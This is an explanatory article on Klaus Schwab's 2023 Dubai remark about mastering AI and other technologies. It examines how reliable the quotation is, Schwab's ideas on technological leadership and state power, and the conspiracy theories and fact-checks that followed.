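# Klaus Schwab on AI mastery and geopolitical power

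## What did Schwab say in Dubai in February 2023?

In a short address to a conference of governments in Dubai on 13 February 2023, Klaus Schwab listed new technologies, beginning with artificial intelligence (AI), and said that whoever masters them will "in some way" be master of the world. Schwab is the German economist who founded the World Economic Forum, which holds a yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Critics of the Forum picked up the remark within a day. The idea that a lead in technology decides who holds power is much older than the speech and still disputed.

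### Schwab, the Forum and the Dubai summit

Schwab founded the World Economic Forum in 1971. Its *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023) describes it as an impartial, not-for-profit "International Organization for Public-Private Cooperation". Heads of government, ministers and chief executives attend its meetings, and its staff run joint projects with governments and firms. It cannot pass laws or bind anyone. Schwab was its Founder and Executive Chairman when he spoke in Dubai, according to the short biography in the World Government Summit's *Klaus Schwab*.

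Schwab resigned as chair of the Forum's board in April 2025. That month the board unanimously backed an independent investigation, after the Wall Street Journal reported on a whistleblower's letter alleging financial and ethical misconduct, according to AP News' *World Economic Forum board backs launch of independent probe* (2025). Schwab denied the accusations. In August the World Economic Forum (2025) announced that the investigation had found "no evidence of material wrongdoing" by Schwab, and "minor irregularities" where the line between personal contributions and Forum business had blurred. In 2026 the Brazilian business site NeoFeed relayed a Wall Street Journal report that internal documents from the investigating lawyers were much harsher than the public statement, and that Schwab wanted a formal role again. In December 2026 the board voted to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde,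 the outgoing president of the European Central Bank, who is to start in March 2027, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026).

The World Government Summit in Dubai is a conference and has no governing powers. Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai, founded it in 2013 as the Government Summit, and it became the World Government Summit in 2016, according to Jacob Nordangard's *Klaus Schwab*, a hostile but detailed essay on the 2023 event. The organisers switched to the plural, World Governments Summit, in 2024, as the technology site The Sociable (2024) noted. The Forum is a founding partner, and Nordangard reports that Schwab has likened the summit to a "little brother" of Davos. The tenth edition ran from 13 to 15 February 2023 under the slogan "Shaping Future Governments", according to the Dubai Media Office's *World Government Summit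 2023 to kick off on 13 Feb*. Presidents, ministers and company heads attended, and the opening-day speakers included the president of Egypt and the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization.

Schwab uses the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for the present wave of technologies, including AI, biotechnology and robotics, which he says join the physical, digital and biological worlds. In his account, steam power, the assembly line and digitisation marked the first three revolutions. He wrote a book with that title in 2015, and it came out in 2016. He told the Dubai audience that he had listed "23 or 24 technologies" in the book, that readers had taken it for science fiction, and that all of those technologies had since become real.

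### The address, in order

Schwab was scheduled to give a ten-minute keynote address, "The State of the World", at 09:15, according to the agenda of the World Government Summit (2023). The summit's page for the address, *The State of the World* (2023), has no transcript, so the order and wording of Schwab's remarks have to come from the reporters and critics who quoted them.

According to Arab News' *Future bright for nations that embrace technology* (2023), Al Gergawi had already told the hall that "ownership of data is power" and predicted that struggles over technology would replace geopolitics as "the new war".

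Schwab began by objecting to the word "crisis". At Davos the month before, people had worried about whether humanity could cope with so many troubles at once. Dhanusha Gokulan (2023) reported in *WGS 2023*, for Gulf News, that Schwab instead saw the world as going through deep transformations. Schwab's distinction was that after a crisis people want to get back to where they were as fast as they can, while in a transformation they try to manage the change and come out of it better off. He then picked out three transformations.

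Schwab began with energy, saying that the world would have 10 billion people by 2050, all needing energy, while governments had to cut net carbon emissions to zero under the Paris Agreement. He put the cost at up to $3 trillion a year and added that global supply chains were also being reshaped on a large scale.

Politics came next. A world with one superpower, Schwab said, was giving way to one in which several powers compete for that rank. His examples were an odd mixture: India as an aspiring superpower, "rogue states", and some technology and social media companies that had, in his view, become superpowers already. The result was a more fragmented world, "but hopefully not fractured", and his remedy was to "re-globalise" it through closer cooperation. (Arab News had him recommending "deglobalization", which is surely a slip, since both Gokulan and Nordangard recorded the opposite.)

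Schwab then told the audience that technological change usually follows an S-curve, in which uptake starts slowly, climbs steeply and finally levels off. He said the world was just entering the steep part, which he called the "exponential phase". He listed AI, the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), new space technologies and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things), and said life in ten years would be "completely different". According to Nordangard's transcription, he also said that "who masters those technologies, in some way, will be the master of the world."

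Schwab spent the rest of the speech advising governments. The fact-checking site Snopes counted four factors in his advice, the last being resilience. They are probably the four that Gokulan's report lists in this order: ambition, keeping pace with new technology, constant retraining and resilience. Schwab said a government cannot catch up with the new technologies and has to be "a front runner", or it "will be on the losing side". Resilience meant the capacity to bounce back from "black swans", a common term for rare and damaging events that nobody sees coming. Schwab described them as "unpleasant surprises".

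### The exchange with Al Gergawi

Some of the remarks that reporters attributed to Schwab that morning come from a conversation with Al Gergawi rather than from the address. The agenda does not list the conversation separately, but it almost certainly followed the speech directly, on the same stage. Gulf News' *Watch live* (2023), a running log of the day, lists Schwab's keynote first, then further remarks by Al Gergawi and Schwab, and only then the climate finance session. Arab News treated the speech and the conversation as a single session. Schwab again gave a speech and then talked with Al Gergawi a year later, according to Gulf News' *Use technology to create humanocracy, Klaus Schwab tells leaders*.

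The most important remark to read alongside the "master of the world" sentence seems to come from the conversation. Gokulan reported that Schwab was asked what would follow the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and that he expected that revolution to stay relevant for at least another five to seven years. *Fourth industrial revolution could ‘escape our power to master’* (The Sociable, 2023) quotes his reply at the greatest length. Schwab said the revolution would be on people's minds for years to come, but he had a "deep concern" that unless countries worked together "on a global scale" and shaped the necessary policies, the technologies "will escape our power to master those technologies".

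Schwab also worried that change was coming too fast for citizens to understand, and that people who do not understand it become fearful and "react negatively". He saw the first effects in the polarisation of public opinion in many countries, which he attributed partly to a feeling "that we lose control over our own fate". He thought governments had to explain the technologies and show that they could do good.

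Schwab's two uses of "master" were probably a few minutes apart. He described mastery as something the winner has in his prepared speech, and as something everybody might lose when he answered a question.

### How reliable is the wording?

The famous sentence is missing from the accounts closest to the event. Gokulan did not print it, nor did Arab News. Tariq Al Fahaam (2023), in *Klaus Schwab urges new mechanisms to boost international cooperation*, the summit's own press release, quoted Schwab on "a major change coming during the next 10 years" and went straight on to the need for ambitious governments. The missing sentence would have stood exactly there. (Al Fahaam's quotations are loose in any case. "Synthetic biology" has turned into "industrial biology", probably on a trip through Arabic, where one word can mean both "artificial" and "industrial".)

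The wording therefore comes only from writers who dislike the Forum. The Sociable called Schwab an "unelected globalist", and Nordangard's subtitle refers to plans for world domination. Still, they probably quoted him accurately here. Their two versions agree almost word for word, and their other quotations match the friendlier coverage where the two overlap. Arab News gives the warning that governments cannot catch up, in nearly the same words as Nordangard, and the Gulf News log gives the line about the revolution staying in people's minds much as The Sociable does.

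Reporters in the hall may simply not have thought Schwab's line about a master of the world was newsworthy. The write-ups were short, and the speech also covered energy, supply chains and the decline of American dominance. Al Fahaam may have left the line out of the organisers' release on purpose, because it fits awkwardly in a text about international cooperation. But Arab News did print the equally competitive advice to be "at the forefront", which is some evidence against deliberate omission.

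Small errors have crept into the retellings, and some of them change the meaning:

- Nordangard has "the master of the world", The Sociable "the masters of the world". The singular suggests one winner who takes everything, while the plural leaves room for several.
- The Trumpet's *Klaus Schwab Promotes Fourth Industrial Revolution at World Government Summit*, from a magazine that reads the news through biblical prophecy, dates the speech to 14 February, a day late. It also has Schwab saying that whoever masters AI will be master of the world, which drops the rest of his list.
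- Gokulan has Schwab advising officials "to be on time to catch-up" with new technologies, close to the reverse of what Arab News and Nordangard both quote. Two separate records against one make the front-runner version the safer.
- Gokulan also turned the "deep concern" into advice on keeping government out of the hands of AI. In the fuller quotation Schwab was talking about all the technologies, and about people losing their hold on them.
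- Snopes placed the summit in Abu Dhabi. It was in Dubai, at the Madinat Jumeirah resort.

### Two meanings of mastery

In context, the sentence is a weaker claim than the version people usually repeat. Schwab was talking about a group of technologies and had said explicitly that he did not mean AI alone. He also said "in some way" without specifying which way, which commits him to very little. A country could be master of the world "in some way" by having the strongest army, collecting most of the profits, or writing the technical standards that everyone else has to follow.

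He did not name the master either. The sentence could refer equally to a country or a company. An audience of officials would naturally think of states, and the advice that followed was for governments, but a few minutes earlier Schwab had counted technology companies among the superpowers. The sentence does not identify the Forum or Schwab himself as the master.

The word "masters" is harder to interpret, since it could mean inventing a technology, manufacturing it, owning it, using it well or keeping it in check. Schwab comes closest to defining it in the address when he advises governments to be front runners and stay off "the losing side". On that reading, mastery means being ahead of rivals in a technology, which can be called mastery as lead. Schwab urged this on every government in the hall, but they cannot all be ahead because a lead is relative to others.

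Schwab's "deep concern" needs a different definition of mastery, as control, meaning people's ability to keep a technology doing what they want. When technologies "escape our power", nobody is directing them properly any more, not even a rival. The pronouns reflect this difference, since "who masters" refers to a winner among competitors and "our power to master" refers to people in general.

Leadership in AI and control over it can exist separately. A country might build the strongest AI systems and still fail to make them behave as intended, while a country far behind can still help write and enforce the rules that keep the technology under control. Schwab wanted both leadership and control, but he made control depend on governments shaping policy together, which is difficult when they are also trying to get ahead of one another, as he had just urged them to do.

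## How does Schwab think technology decides which states are powerful?

Schwab thinks that the country that leads a wave of industrial technology becomes the leading power of its time, and that this will happen again with the Fourth Industrial Revolution. He wrote this in an essay for the Forum's 2019 meeting at Davos, four years before the "master of the world" sentence. The Philippine news site Rappler carried the essay in full. Most of the essay argues for a new system of international cooperation that he called Globalization 4.0. Its short passage on power is more explicit than anything he said in Dubai.

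### The argument of the Davos essay

Schwab's reasoning goes like this:

- Britain gained from the first industrial revolution and became the dominant global power.
- The United States came next, and built its influence by "taking ownership" of the second and third.
- Those three revolutions also divided the world into industrialised and developing nations, so missing one had lasting costs.
- Positions are now open again. Countries are competing to lead the fourth revolution, and that leadership is the base for "future economic and political power".

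This is bolder than the 2023 sentence because Schwab leaves out "in some way", but slightly more careful because a country still has to build something on a base. Two dominant powers are weak evidence for a rule, and Schwab does not explain how industrial leadership led to political dominance in either case.

He then gives governments three options. They can protect the people the changes have left behind, which he thinks brings a short-term political advantage but makes the country less competitive later. They can leave matters to business, which requires companies that are ready and able to drive the change. Or they can "mobilize all forces" to embrace the revolution and reach "a leadership position". Schwab doesn't say outright which he prefers, but mobilisation is the only option he lists without a drawback or a condition.

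Schwab overstates the conflict between supporting displaced workers and pursuing technological leadership, since a government can do both. Elsewhere in the essay, he calls national cohesion "paramount" and asks for new tax and education systems. He is probably thinking of protection that replaces change, such as propping up a dying industry.

Schwab's case for mobilising depends at least as much on a claim about trade as on the history, though he gives the claim only half a sentence. In the standard theory of comparative advantage, a country gains by specialising in whatever it does least badly, even if another country does everything better, so a country in second place can still do fairly well. Schwab writes that the future economy will no longer work this way, and will depend on platforms and systems that cross national borders. (He attributes the theory to Adam Smith, though economists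 usually credit David Ricardo.) If he is right, falling behind will do a country far more harm than it used to.

### Why an early lead would pay

Schwab's speeches and his 2016 book partly supply the missing defence. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* worries that automation could "abruptly erode" the advantage developing countries have in labour-intensive goods and devastate economies that are now thriving. A country that sells cheap labour has little else to offer once machines are cheaper. This is a reason to doubt that specialisation will protect latecomers, though it applies much more to poor countries than to, say, Germany or Japan.

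Schwab also thinks that speed matters more than size. At the 2015 Dubai summit he told officials that "it's the fast fish which eats the slow fish", as Botros reported in *The fast fish eats the slow fish*. He compared technological change to a tsunami, which gives some warning and then hits suddenly, so a government that waits to see what works may have no time to copy it. The line suited the United Arab Emirates, a small, rich country that Schwab had just congratulated on ranking 12th in the world for competitiveness.

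The image of fast fish eating slow ones doesn't quite support the 2019 argument, because it implies that a leader is safe only while it stays the fastest. A lead becomes lasting dominance only if being first brings an advantage that later arrivals can't get. Schwab does use the phrase "first-mover advantage" in the Davos essay, but about personal incomes. He predicts that wages will largely give way to returns from creative work, venture capital and being first. He mentions "winner takes all" in a similar context, as a notion that gains strength when the gap between winners and losers widens. He says that timely policy will shape each country's "standing and power", and a reader can easily extend the first-mover idea to states, but he never argues that national first movers keep their lead.

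His other explanation is talent. At a summit in Dubai in 2016, he said that "talent-ism" had in some ways replaced capitalism and that governments should put "the whole emphasis" on developing human capital, according to the summit's press release. Harvard Kennedy School's *Schwab's Wiener Lecture points to challenges and opportunities of new industrial revolution* (2017) reports his prediction that talent will replace capital as the building block of the economy. At a summit of South-East Asian leaders in Jakarta in 2023, he said that innovation would become the key competitive factor, "and not anymore low-cost or the availability of capital", as The Sociable quoted him.

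Schwab offers no reason to think that talent matters more than capital, and his own evidence makes them hard to separate because they seem to turn up in the same places. He argues in the book that North American companies are the most innovative in the world, and points out that they attract the top talent and command most of the world's venture capital. He also praises OpenAI, then a new non-profit AI laboratory, and notes that it started with $1 billion in committed funding.

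### Complications in the 2016 book

The book followed a December 2015 essay in Foreign Affairs, also called *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, in which Schwab (2015) called for a response from "all stakeholders of the global polity". States have a less secure place in the book than in the Davos essay. Schwab writes that power is shifting from states to non-state actors, and from established institutions to loose networks. He quotes the writer Moisés Naím, who says power has become "easier to get, harder to use, and easier to lose". Schwab gives the example of WikiLeaks, a tiny organisation that took on a very large state. But he also says that while technology might let citizens get around government supervision, new means of surveillance might equally produce "all-too-powerful public authorities".

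The book and the essay are compatible, since a government can lose ground to its own companies and still gain on other governments. But the benefit of leading looks smaller, or at least harder for a government to obtain. The Forum has since moved further in this direction. Open Magazine's *AI and Geopolitical Conflicts Are Rewriting Global Security Rules, Warns WEF* (2026) describes a Forum report on how private companies control much of the technology behind AI and why governments need long-term partnerships with them.

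In the book, Schwab also describes how countries win in less martial terms. He expects large economic gains for countries that establish the international norms others prefer in fields such as 5G communications, commercial drones and digital health. Countries that write rules to favour their own producers and keep foreign competitors out risk becoming "the laggards of the new digital economy". On this view, leadership comes partly from persuading other countries to adopt a standard.

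The sentence in the book that sounds most like the 2023 remark is probably not Schwab's. It says that an entity with "root access is almost omnipotent", root access being an administrator's permission to change anything on a computer system. It appears in a box on the principles of regulation, credited to a Forum body, the Global Agenda Council on Software & Society, and a paper of November 2015. It also concerns a different inequality, between people who understand the technology and people who merely use it. Schwab chose to print the box, so he presumably didn't object to it, but quoting the line as his own theory of how states rule the world would misrepresent both its author and its subject.

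A passage that Schwab quotes openly may be a better guide to his thinking. In it, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". This is very nearly the distinction between mastering AI in the sense of taking the lead in it and mastering it in the sense of keeping it under control. Schwab had encountered both ideas seven years before he used "master" in both senses on one morning in Dubai.

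### War and weapons

Schwab gives international security its own section in the book because he thinks people outside governments and the defence industry discuss it too little. His main worry there is how many people will be able to do serious harm, whereas the Davos essay would lead a reader to expect him to say that the most advanced army wins.

Schwab begins by arguing that the line between war and peace is blurring. Conflicts increasingly mix battlefield methods with those of armed groups, and an organisation such as ISIS can hold territory in the Middle East while recruiting from more than 100 countries. He expects cyberattacks to feature in almost any future conflict between reasonably advanced opponents, since each would try to disrupt the other's sensors and communications. This lowers the threshold for war. Power grids, hospitals and water supplies become targets, and the victim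 may not know who attacked, or even that an attack took place. He adds that governments have not agreed on what counts as a cyberattack, let alone how to respond appropriately.

Schwab foresees a "robo-war" that will transform conflict, fought with autonomous weapons that can select a target and fire without a human decision. He cites examples that already existed. Samsung had built armed robots for border posts in the Korean Demilitarized Zone, though humans controlled them for the moment, and Britain had tested Taranis, a stealth aircraft that could fly to a destination and find a target with little help. He also lists military uses of space, engineered viruses, and drones. He says the United States leads in drones, but the technology is spreading and getting cheaper. He sees some benefits too, including more precise weapons and better protective gear for soldiers.

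Schwab thinks the result is a "democratization of the capacity to inflict damage". He argues that fear of mutual destruction kept a kind of peace during the Cold War because only a few states could destroy each other and they were roughly balanced. This deterrence works less well when many groups with different aims can get the weapons. He wants binding agreements and shared ethical standards, but expects regulators to lag behind the technology and suggests that companies and other non-state actors may have to take the lead.

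This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a master. A country can invent the best drones, and a few years later its enemies and some criminal gangs may have bought adequate ones. The inventor may still be stronger than everyone else, but it is less safe than before, and its lead gives it no obvious way to fix that.

### Can every state lead while all states make the rules?

Schwab asks each government to try to lead, and all of them to make common rules. These demands don't flatly contradict each other. Companies compete under the same law, and Schwab gives a good example from the Cold War. The Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about most things but still signed a treaty to limit missile defences, because each understood that remaining vulnerable to the other was its best protection.

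If by "lead" Schwab means that every country should try to be in the front group, or first in some field of its own, many can succeed. But most governments that follow his advice would then not get the reward he describes in the Davos essay, which is the position that Britain and later the United States held.

Two difficulties are harder to get around. The first is that rules take time to follow, and Schwab says that speed decides who wins. A country that holds back an AI system for months of safety tests falls behind if a rival releases a similar one untested, so it would need good evidence that the rival was testing too before agreeing to wait. The second is that countries also compete over the rules themselves. If they profit from getting their own norms adopted, as he says in the book, each will propose rules that suit its own companies.

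Schwab's best answer is in the Davos essay, where he suggests that the world may have to rely more on "coordination" and less on cooperation. He uses the word to mean that countries pursue the same objectives out of shared interest while keeping their own views, concepts and value systems. His examples are the Paris Agreement on climate change and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. For AI, this might mean that the United States, China and the European Union all commit to keeping powerful systems under human control, each through its own laws.

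This is a sensible answer to disagreement about values, but it helps much less with competition for position. Countries need a common objective to coordinate, and they cannot all be ahead of one another. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target and has no penalty for missing it. That may be tolerable for emissions, because a country that misses its target does not gain control over the others. But in a race that Schwab believes will settle who holds power, a country that cheats could win outright, and he offers no way of checking on anyone. The essay also isn't fully consistent on values, since one of the ten "global dialogues" he proposes, on technology policy, is supposed to give AI and gene editing a common "values-based framework".

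The proposal has fared poorly. Schwab told the Dubai summit in 2025 that international efforts on the new technologies were "not enough", according to Arab News' *Governments need to regulate AI tech, says Klaus Schwab* (2025). The *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), from the World Economic Forum, which he founded, described the division of the world economy along geopolitical lines as "firmly in place".

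### China and the United States

Schwab has long expected China to be among the leaders. In December 2015, within days of the Foreign Affairs essay, he said at an internet conference in Wuzhen that the country would play a leading role in the new wave of technology, according to China Daily's *China set for leading role in Industry 4.0* (2015). In the book he is more reserved about China. He puts North America and the European Union in front, and cites an estimate that China's innovation performance had risen from 35% of the EU's level in 2006 to 49% in 2015.

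Schwab spoke most warmly of China in April 2019, three months after the Davos essay, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. In *Keynote Speech by Professor Klaus Schwab at the Opening Plenary*, Schwab (2019) said that "China shapes a new economic world order" and that the initiative could become a "shining model" for Globalization 4.0. His reason was that China organises and leads a growing share of the world's production chains. He added that its share of world output had grown from under 2% to almost 20% in 40 years. He said little about inventing new technology, which suggests that his working idea of national power is broader than the one in the Davos essay. He also, in effect, asked China's critics to accept that nations have different ideas of how to govern a society, which is another appeal for coordination.

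In November 2022, Schwab told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in Bangkok that China was "a role model for many countries". The transcript from Grabien's *Klaus Schwab Says China Is a 'Role Model for Many Countries'* shows that he had just praised the country's achievements over 40 years, and that he immediately added that each country should choose its own system. Fox News reported both the remark and the qualification, and noted that he did not say which aspects of the Chinese model he had in mind. The qualification shows that he was not proposing that the West copy China, but he was still very polite to an authoritarian government on its own television channel.

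These views do not amount to backing China against the United States. Before an earlier Davos meeting, Schwab told TIME that relations between the two countries worried him most. In TIME in January 2025, he wrote that the United States had historically led in new technologies and that China had made them a national priority. He called it "tempting" to see this as a competition, but said that what mattered was working together and that humanity's success did not lie in predicting which nation would lead in AI.

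### From the Fourth Industrial Revolution to the Intelligent Age

That essay dates from a period when Schwab largely stopped talking about winners. At the 2024 Dubai summit, a year after the "master of the world" speech, he set governments three goals: to use technology for a more sustainable and humane world, to bring their populations along, and to set up ethical frameworks for AI. The World Governments Summit's *World will be different in 10 years, we need ethical framework* (2024) does not mention front runners or losers. Gulf News reported that he wanted a "humanocracy", his word for a world that uses technology to develop human potential, and that he told the audience to expect the new era within 10 to 15 years.

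Schwab had already called the coming era an "intelligent age" in that speech, and he developed the idea in September in his World Economic Forum essay *The Intelligent Age* (2024). He wrote that AI, quantum computing and blockchain had carried the world beyond an industrial shift into a revolution of society as a whole. He called for "geopolitical intelligence", which includes "fostering collaboration rather than competition", and for all nations to have a say in shaping the future, whatever their level of development. This is nearly the opposite of the advice to mobilise all forces and take the lead.

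Schwab still stressed urgency in Dubai in February 2025. He said that governments had to adapt "at lightning speed" and had only years to do so, where earlier revolutions had allowed generations, according to the World Governments Summit's *Klaus Schwab outlines role of governments in adapting to 'Intelligent Age' transformation* (2025). The Sociable quotes him as saying that the transition "will only be mastered if all stakeholders of global society work together", whereas in 2023 he had said that whoever mastered the technologies would be master over others.

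In the same speech, Schwab said that governments should not regulate AI like nuclear technology, because AI is an "enabling technology". Eleven months later, at the first Davos meeting after Schwab's resignation, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, compared AI chips to nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Schwab was discussing rules for a whole technology and Amodei was discussing chips, but the executives building AI had by then become blunter about national rivalry than Schwab was.

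Since leaving the Forum, Schwab has written mostly about companies and society. In *The End of Business as Usual*, Schwab (2025) says that the firms that shape the next decade will be the boldest, not necessarily the biggest, which applies his fast-fish idea to companies. The publicity for his November 2025 book, *Thriving and Leading in the Intelligent Age*, calls intelligence "the new frontier of power", though that may be the publisher's phrase. His book *Restoring Truth and Trust* (2026) came out in January. According to Firstpost, he argued in a message that month that the loss of trust had weakened cooperation between nations, which at least partly explains why coordination has not gone better.

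In February 2026, Schwab returned to an older theme, saying that power no longer belongs to those who control resources but to "those who control ...", according to Republic World's *Intelligence Replaces Energy as Primary Source Of Power* (2026). He had been saying something similar about resources since the Dubai summit of 2015. The 2026 claim is hard to reconcile with his September 2024 essay, which warned about the "vast energy demands" of AI computing. If algorithms need that much electricity, whoever supplies it keeps a good deal of power. He again didn't specify who the controllers are, and "control" could mean owning the algorithms or being able to make them behave.

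## Why did the remark alarm people, and were they right?

The remark alarmed people who already suspected the Forum of wanting to run the world, because its founder had spoken of a "master of the world" at the World Government Summit. They were wrong to read the remark as a plan. They had better reason to worry about how much influence an unelected body with corporate members has over governments, but the speech added no new grounds for that worry.

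### Why critics were already listening

Much of the suspicion dates from the pandemic. On 3 June 2020, Schwab and the then Prince of Wales announced the Great Reset, a COVID-19 recovery programme and the theme of the World Economic Forum's next annual meeting. In the Forum's press release for the launch, *The Great Reset* (2020), Schwab called for a "new social contract" and a move from shareholder capitalism to "stakeholder responsibility", roughly the idea that companies should consider workers and society as well as their owners. He also said that the pandemic had sped up the move into the Fourth Industrial Revolution, so anyone who distrusted the Great Reset had a reason to distrust what he said about AI too.

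"Great Reset" also refers to the conspiracy theories that grew up around the programme. Christensen and Au (2023), in *The Great Reset and the Cultural Boundaries of Conspiracy Theory*, describe the broad version, in which liberal leaders and corporate elites are using the pandemic as a pretext to set up an authoritarian world government. Online mentions jumped after Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, told a United Nations conference in September 2020 that the pandemic was an opportunity for a "reset". Two months later Pierre Poilievre, a prominent Canadian Conservative, posted a petition to stop it. Christensen and Au also cite a 2021 survey in which 40% of Canadians agreed that a small group secretly manipulates world events, including the pandemic.

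The phrase also spread on American television. *Davos conspiracy theories* (Tulp, 2023), an Associated Press report, cites a count of its mentions on Fox News: about 20 in 2020, 30 in 2021 and more than 60 in 2022. Even the 2022 figure is only a little over one a week, and the count can't separate believers from sceptics. But mentions were clearly rising just before Schwab went to Dubai, and they were most frequent on two prime-time talk shows, *The Ingraham Angle* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*.

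Some of this was dangerous. In *The Great Reset*, ISD, a research group that tracks extremism, describes an image that falsely presented Schwab as a descendant of the Rothschild family, a frequent target of antisemitic conspiracy theories. O'Brien (2022), in *From Davos to death threats*, reports that the Forum had received more death threats than its head of media, Yann Zopf, could count.

The word "master" had caused trouble before. At Davos in January 2023, Schwab asked what it takes "to master the future" and answered that it takes a platform for "all stakeholders of global society", as Protothema's *Are they trying to be the boss of Earth?* (2023) reported. Elon Musk, who then ran Twitter, replied there that the phrase "doesn't sound ominous at all", with an eye-roll emoji, according to The Western Journal's *Elon Musk Unsettled by Klaus Schwab's 'Ominous' Opening Remarks* (2023). Schwab's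 use of the word was not new. *The World Economic Forum* (Delivorias, 2016), written for the European Parliament, notes that the theme of the 2016 Davos meeting was "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution". The German verb *meistern* often just means to cope with something difficult, which may explain the habit. Both Davos phrases described something everyone could do together, but the Dubai remark implied that somebody would win, so listeners were right to hear it as harsher.

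The conference was a worldwide summit on government, but its name added to the alarm. Wright (2023) pointed out in *Earthling* that "World Government Summit" could also mean a summit on world government.

### What critics did with the sentence

Reclaim the Net, a website that campaigns against online censorship, quoted Schwab accurately but added that the masters would be "powerful elites". The Sociable made a similar addition at greater length, predicting superhuman abilities for a "select chosen class" and constant surveillance for the "programmable plebs". Schwab had spoken of mastering technologies, but its subheading replaced these with the "fusion" of people's physical, biological and digital identities, an idea from remarks he had made in 2019. Schwab had not named the winner, so readers were bound to wonder who it might be, but the sites were wrong to present a guess as his meaning.

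The magazine The Trumpet identified the master in Schwab's remark with the fierce king "understanding dark sentences" foretold in the Book of Daniel. It notes that one Hebrew lexicon lists "enigma" among the meanings of that phrase, and that British codebreakers working on the German Enigma machine did early work on AI. It concludes that the coming dictator will probably be well versed in such technologies. The argument rests on a coincidence of words, and nothing Schwab said could have counted against it. *The Great Reset Conspiracy Flourishes Amid Continued Pandemic*, published by the ADL, an American group that monitors antisemitism, had recorded similar talk of "the prophecies" before Schwab gave this speech.

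The Trumpet also claims Schwab warned that humanity must accept "global government" to keep digital and genetic weapons from rogue nations. But in the Dubai quotations he asked for shared policies, which governments can adopt without giving up power. The magazine does make one reasonable point, that an effort to keep dangerous technology from dictators could end up giving it to one.

Nordangard focuses on the summit's hosts. Al Gergawi, who chaired the summit, sat on a Forum leadership council, and two other Emirati ministers who helped run the summit had taken part in Young Global Leaders, the Forum's programme for rising public figures. Nordangard calls Dubai a laboratory for Schwab's ideas and says nobody there is allowed to oppose a "surveillance agenda". His evidence includes an online "Technology Radar" from the summit, with a "Big Brother" heading and an entry on scoring citizens.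 He thinks the organisers were celebrating these things. According to the entry he quotes, low scores could lead to "ostracism and, ultimately, exile", which reads at least as much like a warning as a celebration.

Nordangard's facts about the partnership are the most substantial part of these reactions, but they do little to explain Schwab's remark. Schwab had already given much the same advice about leading, to general readers in 2019 and to a business audience in Bangkok in 2022, so he did not devise it for autocrats. Nordangard also quotes the prize Schwab was offering as "the ruler of the world", although his own transcription has "master".

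The crudest case came five months later, in July 2023, and involved a different line. A Twitter user, Matt Wallace, claimed that Schwab had "just publicly admitted" to planning Chinese-style lockdowns all over the world in the next pandemic. The attached video contained only Schwab's sentence from Dubai about resilience and "black swans". Snopes rated the claim false, pointing out that Schwab did not mention a pandemic, China or lockdowns in that sentence. Wallace said Schwab knew such events were coming partly because he was "playing a role in them", but expecting disasters is not evidence of causing them.

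### Was Elon Musk answering Schwab?

Musk spoke at the same summit by video link two days after Schwab. He said people should be a little concerned about becoming "too much of a single world government", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says 'single world government' could lead to end of civilization* (2023). He argued that while Rome was falling, the Islamic world was rising and preserved much of Rome's knowledge, whereas a single world civilisation would have nobody outside it to do the same. He therefore wanted governments to be wary of cooperating too much.

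This contradicts Schwab's call to re-globalise the world, but Musk was probably not replying to him. According to the report, which doesn't mention Schwab, Musk was responding to the summit's name. Musk also said nothing about who would master AI.

People could easily connect the two men because Musk had answered Schwab a month earlier. In January, Musk called the Forum an "unelected world government that the people never asked for and don't want" in reply to a clip of Schwab promoting a Forum project in the metaverse (Fox Business, *Musk rips World Economic Forum*, 2023). The quarrel did not last, and Musk spoke at Davos in January 2026 (Rogelberg, *Elon Musk makes the case*, 2026).

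### Elections, extinction and other claims about AI

The interpretations of the Dubai speech are part of a longer series of claims about Schwab, several of them about AI. The best known is based on a real conversation at Davos in 2017 with Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. Malashenko (2023) transcribed the passage in *Fact Check*, for the site Lead Stories. Schwab described "one fear which I have heard". He said software had moved from analysing to predicting and might next become "prescriptive", so that "you do not even have to have elections anymore" because everyone would already know the result. He then asked Brin, "Can you imagine such a world?"

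Brin went further and wondered why anyone would then need elected leaders, but he neither welcomed nor rejected the prospect. Schwab called it "a crucial issue" and did not say he opposed it, though he could easily have done so.

In August 2023 Alex Jones, the American broadcaster and conspiracy theorist, replayed the exchange on his show. An Instagram post the next day shared the clip with a caption saying that Schwab "openly calls" for AI to replace democratic elections. The Blaze's *Why do we need elections?* later presented him as declaring that voting "will not be necessary". The Blaze's quotations leave out both his opening words about a fear and his closing question to Brin, which makes his description of something people fear sound like a proposal.

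Other claims had no evidence behind them. A 2024 Facebook post claimed that Schwab had said humans who refuse to merge with AI will become extinct. In *FACT CHECK*, written for the site Check Your Fact, Stiller traced this to The People's Voice, a website with a long record of false stories. Jesus Serrano, a Forum spokesperson, told Stiller that Schwab "did not make the statement". The Forum's denial does not settle much by itself, but nobody has produced a recording or identified when or where Schwab supposedly said it.

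The same website claimed that Schwab ordered governments to cooperate with the Forum or lose power during his visit to the 2023 summit of South-East Asian leaders. Full Fact's *World Economic Forum founder has not urged world leaders* reports that all his comments there are online, and that he spoke about cooperation between countries and businesses but gave no such order. The fact-checking site PolitiFact lists other made-up claims, including that he had announced the end of car ownership.

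### A forecast, advice or a plan?

The "master" sentence in Schwab's Dubai remarks reads easily as a forecast that power will go to whoever masters the new technologies, and the lines about front runners as advice to governments on how to avoid losing. A plan to rule would need somebody who intends to rule and some means of doing it, and he mentioned neither. He also urged every government in the room to get ahead in these technologies, which would make little sense if the Forum planned to use them to take charge.

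Good evidence of a plan would have to come from outside the speech. Internal papers might show the Forum assigning tasks to ministers, or officials might testify that its staff gave them orders and punished them for refusing. Politicians with Forum ties might repeatedly break with their own parties, in the same direction and at the Forum's request. There might also be evidence that the Forum controls AI models or the data centres that run them. None of the reactions to the speech includes such evidence.

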